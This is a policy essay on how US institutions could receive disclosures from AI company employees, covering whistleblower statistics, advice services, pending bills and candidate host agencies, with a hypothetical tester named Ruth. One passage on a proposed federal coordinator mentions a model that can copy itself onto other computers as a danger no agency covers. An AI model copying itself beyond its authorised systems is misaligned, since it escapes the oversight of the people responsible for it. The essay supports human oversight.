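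An AI office should also give separate figures for cases in which a company had to change something, because broader totals can mislead. OSHA counted 891 "positive outcomes" for people who complained of retaliation in fiscal 2023, but 868 of them were settlements. In only 23 did OSHA find reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. A settlement may be a good result for the worker, but an employee who read the total as 891 wins would badly misjudge her chances. The FCA's "about a third" has a similar weakness, because it counts a letter to a firm as action along with much tougher measures.

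Publishing the results of tips can also endanger confidentiality. SEC officials told GAO that they don't report the total sanctions that result from tips because the number could help people work out which cases involved a whistleblower. GAO had to estimate the total from the awards the SEC had paid by the end of fiscal 2024, and put it between about $7.3 billion and $22 billion.

### Telling employees that the office exists

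Beri and Baker suggest publicising the contact point through press releases, mandatory training and public endorsements, partly because the SEC's whistleblower programme may have started slowly because too few people knew about it. Ganz and Koch would require AI companies to notify staff of their rights, as California already does for covered employees. Companies may not want to tell staff where to report them, so a legal duty seems better than relying on goodwill.

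The Merit Systems Protection Board found a strong link between training and trust in the protections against reprisal. Among federal employees who agreed that their agency had taught them their rights, 74% thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14% of those who disagreed. Training may not explain the whole difference, since a well-run agency is likely both to train its staff and to treat whistleblowers decently.

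The FCA ran a publicity campaign in 2021, with less encouraging results. Four of the 21 survey respondents named it among their reasons for reporting, but the FCA received 1,041 reports in the year to March 2022, compared with 1,046 the year before. The campaign may have prevented a fall, or led better-informed people to send better reports, but it didn't visibly increase the number. A similar campaign would probably make more difference in AI, where many employees have never heard of any office that wants their reports.

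### Advice before a formal report

Many people want to check whether their concern is serious before telling anyone in authority. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024), wanted employees to have a neutral expert to consult. The law professor Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline in *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024).

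Third Opinion offers something similar, though in writing and more slowly. The non-profit now called AIWI launched it in December 2024, as announced in OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the steps. An employee uses Tor to submit a question that contains no confidential information. Staff then refine the question with her, in an anonymous call if she agrees, and look for independent experts who can answer it. She can propose experts herself and refuse any whose names she doesn't know. Staff relay the answers and any follow-up questions, and delete everything after 21 days without activity.

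Ruth couldn't describe the unreleased model, but she could ask how long safeguards should withstand skilled attackers before a company releases a model that is good at hacking. If three experts said "months" and she knew her company's safeguards lasted a day, she would have good reason to continue with her disclosure. If they said that a day was normal and that companies relied on other defences, she might ask her managers about those defences first.

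AIWI can take several weeks to find experts and gather their answers, and it doesn't promise that it will find anyone or that the answers will be right. The experts can't look at Ruth's logs, so they can tell her what would be alarming but not whether her evidence shows it. If she is still worried, AIWI helps her find an organisation whose conversations with her are legally privileged, which means the law generally keeps them out of court. Most of these organisations have no AI specialists, so AIWI can supply experts to work with them.

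Other help has been more improvised. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman offered to talk to employees about safety at their companies and to put potential whistleblowers in touch with former lab staff, employment lawyers and people who know how to deal with the press. He promised to do this for at least a month and didn't know whether he would continue, so an employee who finds the offer a year later can't be sure that anyone will answer.

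An adviser outside government can promise never to act without the employee's consent, as Third Opinion does. A government office would struggle to make the same promise. If an employee described a model that could shut down hospitals and then asked the official to forget the conversation, the official could hardly agree. People who distrust the government, or who only want to know whether they are overreacting, are therefore more likely to talk to an outside adviser.

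However, the outsiders Ruth consults can't demand the company's test results, delay a release or protect her job. If the danger is real, nobody with any power will know about it during the weeks she spends consulting them. Beri and Baker instead suggest an advice body inside the whistleblower office. It could tell people whether they have the reasonable cause that many laws require.

An official answer would carry more weight than an outsider's. If the advice body told Ruth that her belief was reasonable, she could presumably use that in court if the company fired her. If it wrongly told her that her belief was unreasonable, she would probably drop a justified warning, and she would find it harder to claim afterwards that she had reasonable cause. An official adviser should therefore be far more cautious about saying no than about saying yes or asking for more information.

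An outside service seems better suited to general questions, and an official one to questions that depend on confidential evidence. The two would work best if the outside service knew exactly which official to send people to, but it often has no way to know this now.

### Pressures that a contact point cannot remove

Even if an office answers promptly and keeps reports confidential, an employee may stay silent because of her contract, shares or visa. GAO interviewed six organisations that support whistleblowers or advise on handling their reports, and most of them said that broad non-disclosure agreements deter people who don't realise that a court would probably refuse to uphold them. This is the judgement of experienced specialists and doesn't measure how many people stay silent.

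FTC officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with the agency's investigations, or had limited what they said, because of agreements they had signed. Some agreements require the person to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement, which lets the company prepare its answers before investigators arrive. If an AI office promised secrecy to an employee bound by such a clause, it would be relying on her to break her contract.

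Sayidali and colleagues note that the AI whistleblower bills in Congress would stop companies from enforcing agreements that impede reporting against someone who has already reported. That does little for an employee who is still deciding whether to report. They want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which applies even if nobody has tried to report yet. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty, but companies have kept writing such agreements.

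Legal advice could clear up many of these fears, but two of the specialists GAO interviewed said that lawyers' fees may put people off. Another thought that some whistleblowers expect retaliation from their own employer and worry more about being blacklisted across the whole field. Frontier AI has few large employers, and many of their employees know each other, so a safety tester could reasonably share that worry. It would also be hard to prove that a company had rejected her because of a rumour.

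A company can use shares as leverage even over an employee who keeps her job. Sayidali and colleagues explain that AI employees often can't sell their shares freely and depend on sales that the company arranges. They think it is unclear whether the bills would treat taking shares back as retaliation, because a court might consider the value of shares in a private company too speculative. Ganz and Koch, who co-wrote that article, were more optimistic in their guide a month earlier, which says existing case law makes it likely that people can recover lost equity. In either case, an employee might have to wait years for a court to decide. Both texts recommend that the law mention equity explicitly.

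An employee on a work visa who is fired can also lose the right to stay in the country, and having to leave would make it harder to fight the dismissal in court. Ganz and Koch propose giving whistleblowers temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened. Only the federal government could grant this permission, so a state attorney general couldn't offer it to an employee even if her report was convincing.

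## Should there be one federal office for AI disclosures, and where should it sit?

No federal office has the job of taking disclosures from employees of AI companies. People have proposed one since at least 2024, and several bills in Congress would give parts of the job to existing or new officials. The main whistleblower bill would protect an employee who went to any regulator, but the employee would still have to work out which one to tell.

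### A coordinator, a hotline or a whistleblower office

The most detailed plan appeared in June 2024 and borrows from cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a software flaw can report it to a coordinator, who warns the people able to fix it before the public hears about it. The plan would do the same for "dual-use" AI capabilities, which can help both attackers and defenders. At the time, the government had no clear hub for voluntary reports about them.

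AI companies, outside testers and employees would all report to one coordinator in the federal government. Its staff would work out what kind of danger each report described and send the report to a lead agency, such as CISA for cyberattacks. Some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself onto other computers, belong to no existing agency, so the coordinator would keep those reports until it found someone to take them.

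One scenario in the plan is close to Ruth's case. A company finds that a model it is still training can break into critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and patch vulnerabilities. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. This scenario depends on the company voluntarily reporting what it found, but Ruth's company published the opposite of what its tests found. The plan therefore also calls for a whistleblowing unit with its own AI experts, since the government's existing hotlines don't have them by default.

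In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) proposed a smaller step for California, a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers with set procedures for handling disclosures. They thought this might be even more important than protection from retaliation. In their view, it would reduce companies' risk of leaks to competitors, give whistleblowers more assurance that someone would use their information, and let the state respond sooner.

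The benefit to companies is the least certain of these. A company is better off if its engineer takes trade secrets to a secure office instead of a newspaper, but if she would otherwise have told nobody, the office adds a new risk. Bullock and Arnold argue more convincingly that nobody knows which AI dangers will turn up, so a government should learn to handle reports before it urgently needs to. They warn that otherwise there may be no clear chain of command when a serious report arrives.

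A third version is the dedicated AI whistleblower office that Beri and Baker had in mind when they studied famous cases. A coordinator would get most of its reports from AI companies and would need to stay on good terms with them, while a whistleblower office would often receive reports that a company had lied. If one organisation did both jobs, its whistleblower staff would need enough independence to pursue a company whose cooperation their colleagues wanted to keep.

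### Who is "the appropriate regulatory official"?

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the main whistleblower bill before the U.S. Congress, would forbid employers from punishing people for reporting an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI. It can also be a failure to respond properly when AI creates a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to people's health or safety.

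Outside the company, the bill protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official", the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. It defines eight terms, including "artificial system" and "commerce", but not "appropriate regulatory official". The House version lists the same recipients.

This matters less than it might, because the bill also protects reports to any regulatory or law enforcement agency. Ruth wouldn't lose her protection by choosing the SEC when the FTC would have been better. The bill doesn't require the agency to be federal, so the attorneys general of California and New York should qualify.

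The list may not cover the offices that could best understand her logs, because neither CAISI nor the NSA is obviously a regulatory or law enforcement agency. Ruth could argue that the head of CAISI is the appropriate official for a frontier model, but her company would reply that an office with no rules to enforce has no regulatory officials. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that names an office.

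The bill covers Ruth's unreleased model much better than current federal law does, since she wouldn't need to suspect a crime or point to a broken rule. She might still report too early, because it is hard to say that the company has failed to respond if managers are still considering her test results. She needs only a reasonable belief that it has failed, but that belief becomes easier to defend as the release date approaches, when a warning is less useful.

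The bill wouldn't require anyone who receives a disclosure to acknowledge it, investigate it or pass it on. Its procedures deal with retaliation, and they start with a complaint to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can take the case to federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who wins gets her job back and double the pay she lost.

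Under the bill, a whistleblower must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. The bill adopts the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law for that complaint, and these seem to include its 90-day deadline. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, which could mislead someone who has just lost her job, because the six years apply to the lawsuit.

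The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft, contains another version of the protections. Its list of recipients is nearly identical and doesn't name an office either. It defines an AI violation more narrowly, as a breach of federal law, but it also protects the kinds of disclosures listed in the law for federal employees, which include substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Ruth's lawyer could use that cross-reference to argue that the draft covers disclosures about the unreleased model, though it would be safer for Congress to mention such dangers directly.

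### Where the whistleblower bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee instead of the Judiciary Committee, which he chairs. His office later publicised a letter from 22 groups urging the health committee's chairman to support the bill.

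In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. In late September Grassley also sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November.

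*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still working on additions to the defence bill at the end of November, notably limits on chip sales to China. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to pass AI legislation, partly because President Trump resists anything that might slow the industry. Whistleblower protection probably has better prospects than most AI proposals because it already has sponsors in both parties and doesn't require companies to change their models.

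### The bills that would create a regulator

Whistleblower protection would be more useful if the person receiving the report could stop a dangerous release. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company is only developing it or using it internally.

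That comes close to the power an office would need to act on Ruth's warning. The bill uses California's threshold for deaths, injuries and damage, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes helping people build or release a "cyber weapon". Ruth might therefore not have to argue about whether a human was directing the attack, as she would in California. The bill also bans knowingly false statements in the safety reports companies must publish with new models, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If the false account appeared in such a report, the case would be straightforward to bring.

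But neither of the two reporting channels in the July text fits her second concern. One would let companies and members of the public confidentially report "critical safety incidents", such as a stolen model or a loss of control. The other would let large developers report catastrophic risks that hadn't yet led to an incident. Ruth's concern is a risk that hasn't led to an incident, and she can't use the second channel because she isn't a large developer. If she used the public form anyway, officials could leave her message unread, as they could in California and New York.

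Ruth might do better to tell an auditor. The largest developers would have to hire independent organisations, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess their safety measures. These auditors could interview staff and would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary. An official reading Ruth's own report would have no such deadline. However, the whistleblower bill doesn't list private auditors as recipients, so she would have to argue that the auditor counted as someone working for her employer with authority to investigate.

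The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November to expand incident reporting, among other things, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Congress has some of the same trouble as Ruth in deciding where an AI problem belongs. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that Trahan and Obernolte had split their 269-page Great American AI Act into separate bills because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider the whole bill.

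Two rival proposals would also put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so Ruth could warn officials before they decided whether to approve it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If Congress let those evaluators take disclosures, employees could talk to them much as nuclear workers can already talk to an inspector based at their plant.

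Anthropic has also offered lawmakers a draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would protect whistleblowers and let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. An employee's warning to any other agency would have to reach Commerce before the government could block the model.

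### Comparing the possible hosts

The table compares six places where an office could sit. The column on protected reports assumes that Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as written.

| Host | Would a report there be protected? | Could it judge a safety test? | Could it act against a company? | Could it protect the employee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Doubtful for CAISI, yes for a regulator | Yes, through CAISI | Export controls now, much more under the pending bills | No |
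| Labor | Yes | No | Only over workplace hazards and retaliation | Yes |
| Justice | Yes, the bill names the Attorney General | Only with outside experts | Yes, for crimes and fraud | Very little |
| A new regulator | Yes, if it is a government agency | If it can hire the staff | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| An inspector general | Arguable | Rarely | No, it oversees its own agency | Mainly government staff and contractors |
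| Congress | Yes, any member or committee | Depends on the staff | Can subpoena and question | No |

The 2024 plan identified no obvious agency to house its coordinator. The candidates included the Commerce Department's export bureau and AI testing centre, CISA, and a technology office in the Energy Department. The export bureau already received reports from AI companies under an order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The Energy Department has classified laboratories that could safely check model output containing nuclear secrets. A tester might commit a crime just by mishandling such output, so she would need someone who could lawfully receive it.

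Commerce now looks like the strongest candidate, mainly because the pending bills would give it the power to block models. It also already has the testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its present budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

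The Labor Department is the natural place for retaliation complaints but a poor one for test results. If it took both, Ruth could deal with a single department. But OSHA has to show a company the retaliation complaint against it, so the staff handling her confidential disclosure would have to work separately from the staff handling her complaint. For Ruth, that would be almost the same as dealing with two agencies.

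The Justice Department could bring a case over the false account and already employs people who know how to protect witnesses. But it would struggle to act on a danger that breaks no law, and some employees might hesitate to call prosecutors about a project they worked on.

A new regulator could have the right staff and powers from the start, but setting one up would take longer than adding a unit to Commerce. If it were a self-regulatory body like the one the administration considered in July, it might not be a government agency, so the whistleblower bill might not protect reports to it. If AI companies paid for it, employees would also have some reason to doubt its independence.

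An inspector general would be more useful as a check on the office than as its host. If Commerce officials suppressed Ruth's report to avoid embarrassing a company, their department's inspector general could investigate them. An ombuds officer, who helps people deal with an organisation but usually can't give it orders, could tell her whether anyone had read the report. Neither the inspector general nor the ombuds officer could restrain her employer.

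Congress is getting a little easier to approach. In November a bipartisan group of House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. The whistleblower bill would protect disclosures to its members, as it would to anyone in Congress, and they are more likely than most to recognise what Ruth is describing. But the caucus is informal and can't subpoena a company. A special committee on AI could, but in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against creating one, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

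### One office, or a duty on every agency to forward

Congress could instead require every federal agency to accept AI disclosures and forward them to the right place. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires this of European authorities, and the NRC does something similar when a nuclear concern falls under a state's jurisdiction. One advantage over a single office is that people could start with an agency they already know or trust.

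But forwarding takes time. Suppose each agency had seven days to pass on a report, and Ruth's went from the FTC to the Justice Department before it reached Commerce. She could lose two weeks, half the time available if the company plans to release the model in a month. Staff at both agencies would also see her name, and both would have to recognise that a page of test results was urgent.

A duty to forward works well when the right agency exists but the employee contacted a different one. It would help less with AI dangers that no agency is clearly responsible for. An FTC lawyer who wanted to forward the warning about the unreleased model would have the same trouble as Ruth in deciding where to send it.

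The two ideas could work together. The 2024 plan would create a central office to receive reports, leave the response to specialised agencies, and let people keep contacting those agencies directly. Congress could also require all of those agencies to forward AI disclosures to the central office within a few days, so that reports from employees who didn't know about the office would still reach it.

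A central office can also hold up reports, as the acting Director of National Intelligence did with the Ukraine complaint in 2019. The law should therefore set a deadline for the office to pass reports on, and should keep protecting people who go directly to Congress or another agency. The whistleblower bill's long list of recipients would be valuable even if Congress named a main one, because employees could go elsewhere if that office delayed their reports.

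### Few reports, and few people who can read them

The 2024 plan estimated that its coordinator would receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from the five to ten companies developing the most advanced models. It budgeted for 15 staff and about $8 million a year. Each employee would handle roughly 7 to 67 reports a year, while rough figures for the SEC's whistleblower office suggest hundreds of tips per employee. The estimate is old and includes reports from companies as well as whistleblowers, but so few people see frontier safety tests that an office for them shouldn't need hundreds of staff.

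Finding the right 15 people would be harder. The plan allowed $400,000 for each, which would have to cover other employment costs as well as pay. The median engineer at Anthropic earns considerably more than $400,000. Some people would accept less to do this work, but the office would compete for them with the companies it received reports about.

Reviewers' independence would also be a problem. Someone who can interpret Ruth's logs has quite possibly worked at one of a handful of companies, may still own its shares, and may know her. Ruth might reasonably refuse to talk to a former colleague of her manager. The office would need rules about shares and past employers, and would have to let a whistleblower object to a particular reviewer, all of which would further shrink an already short list of candidates.

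The office could have a small permanent team read every report and ask CAISI or the national laboratories to run difficult tests, without telling them who made the report. Even good experts would disagree about some results, because there are few agreed standards for when a capability becomes dangerous, so an office with only one expert in cyberattacks would rely heavily on that person's opinion.

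### Would it attract too many weak tips?

A single federal office might attract many reports if it used one form for everyone, as the SEC's experience with two prolific senders suggests. The FRONTIER Act's incident channel would be open to any member of the public. The bill understandably doesn't require officials to review every public report, but employees' reports would be mixed in with the rest and could also go unreviewed.

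A separate form for people who work with AI companies would solve much of this, as the EU's whistleblower tool shows. The 2024 plan suggests giving known experts an electronic signature so that officials read their reports first. That would help professional testers but not people who want to stay anonymous. A few questions that only an insider could answer would work better for them, provided the answers didn't identify them.

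### Would it put too many secrets in one place?

An office that held test results from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and companies would worry about leaks to competitors. Some of the evidence would also be dangerous in itself. If Ruth's logs include working attacks, for example, a thief could use them without access to the model.

The office could limit the damage by collecting less information and restricting access to it. Under the 2024 plan, reports would leave out how a company designed and trained its model, the information rivals would most want. The FRONTIER Act would restrict access to officials with a specific need to know. Officials could also inspect the most sensitive logs at the company, if they had the power.

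Without the office, an employee who doesn't know whom to tell may send the same documents to two agencies, a senator's staff and a journalist. Most of these recipients will have weaker security than an office built for the purpose. One well-protected collection is probably safer than several poorly protected ones, though a theft from it would be worse.

### Could the government capture the office, or close it?

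The Commerce Secretary rebranded the AI Safety Institute in 2025 without needing permission from Congress, because Congress had never formally authorised the institute. An administration could do the same to a whistleblower office that existed only by executive decision.

A statute would make the office harder to close but wouldn't make it independent. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security and would decide alone whether to suspend a model. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice, so a politically connected company might need to persuade only the Secretary.

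Commerce's recent handling of chip exports shows why this is a concern. Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the department's agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and handing a possible crime to prosecutors can be normal. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Secretary's family influenced his decisions. An Nvidia employee with evidence about chip exports would still understandably have doubts about reporting to Commerce.

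Congress could reduce the risk by having copies of serious disclosures sent outside the department. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for incident reports by letting state attorneys general choose to receive them. If Ruth's report went to California's attorney general as well as to Commerce, a Secretary who ignored it would know that somebody else had read it. Extra copies would also make a leak more likely, so it would make sense to share the substance without her name.

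### Is an office pointless without a law to enforce?

This objection has some force because federal AI safety policy is still largely voluntary. An office could confirm everything Ruth says about the unreleased model and still have no power to delay its release. If that happened a few times, employees would learn that reporting was useless, and the office might damage their trust more than having no office would.

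But the objection is overstated. The false account may already break securities or consumer law, and an office could quickly send it to the right enforcers. Officials who know that a model is good at cyberattacks can warn hospitals and help them patch their software. They can also ask the company to wait. If the company refuses, they may find another power to use, as they did with export controls in June 2026.

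Legislators could also learn from the reports what a law needs to cover. If an office received 20 credible warnings in a year and could act on only three, Congress would have much better evidence than it has now of which powers are missing. In the meantime, a new office should be honest with employees about its limits. It could publish a short list of what it can do about a danger that breaks no law, so that Ruth can decide whether reporting one is worth the risk to her job.

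### What if employees are afraid of any government line?

Some employees might trust an office's staff and still fear what the White House would do with their information. Even before the export controls of June 2026, the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An Anthropic employee with a safety concern could worry that officials would use it as a pretext to punish the company. An employee at another company might expect officials to ignore her, since Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as coming from "negative forces".

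This makes it harder to decide how much power the office should have. Charlie Bullock, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that a President who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse the powers to make rules and to shut down models. He thinks that even people who take safety seriously might weaken both powers if they didn't trust the executive branch. That would reassure employees who fear misuse but discourage those who fear that nothing will happen after they report.

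Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic's draft does, is a reasonable compromise. Officials could still act on Ruth's warning, but they would have to show a court that the danger was real. The hearing could take time. It might also expose the source of the evidence, so the judge would need a way to examine her logs in private.

An organisation outside government could also receive reports. Carnegie Mellon University hosts a coordination centre that has long taken reports of software flaws, and the 2024 plan treats a similar body for AI as a fallback. Creating one wouldn't require an Act of Congress, and it could probably hire more easily. But neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists such a body as a recipient, so Ruth could lose her job for reporting to it and have no claim under either. Congress could fix that by naming the body in the law.

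Before Congress acts, Commerce could also name an official at CAISI to receive disclosures and publish how that person would handle them. SB 53 would probably protect covered employees in California who reported a catastrophic danger to that official. The official couldn't stop a release, and employees elsewhere might have no protection. But many of the people who test frontier models work in California, and they would at least know whom to contact.
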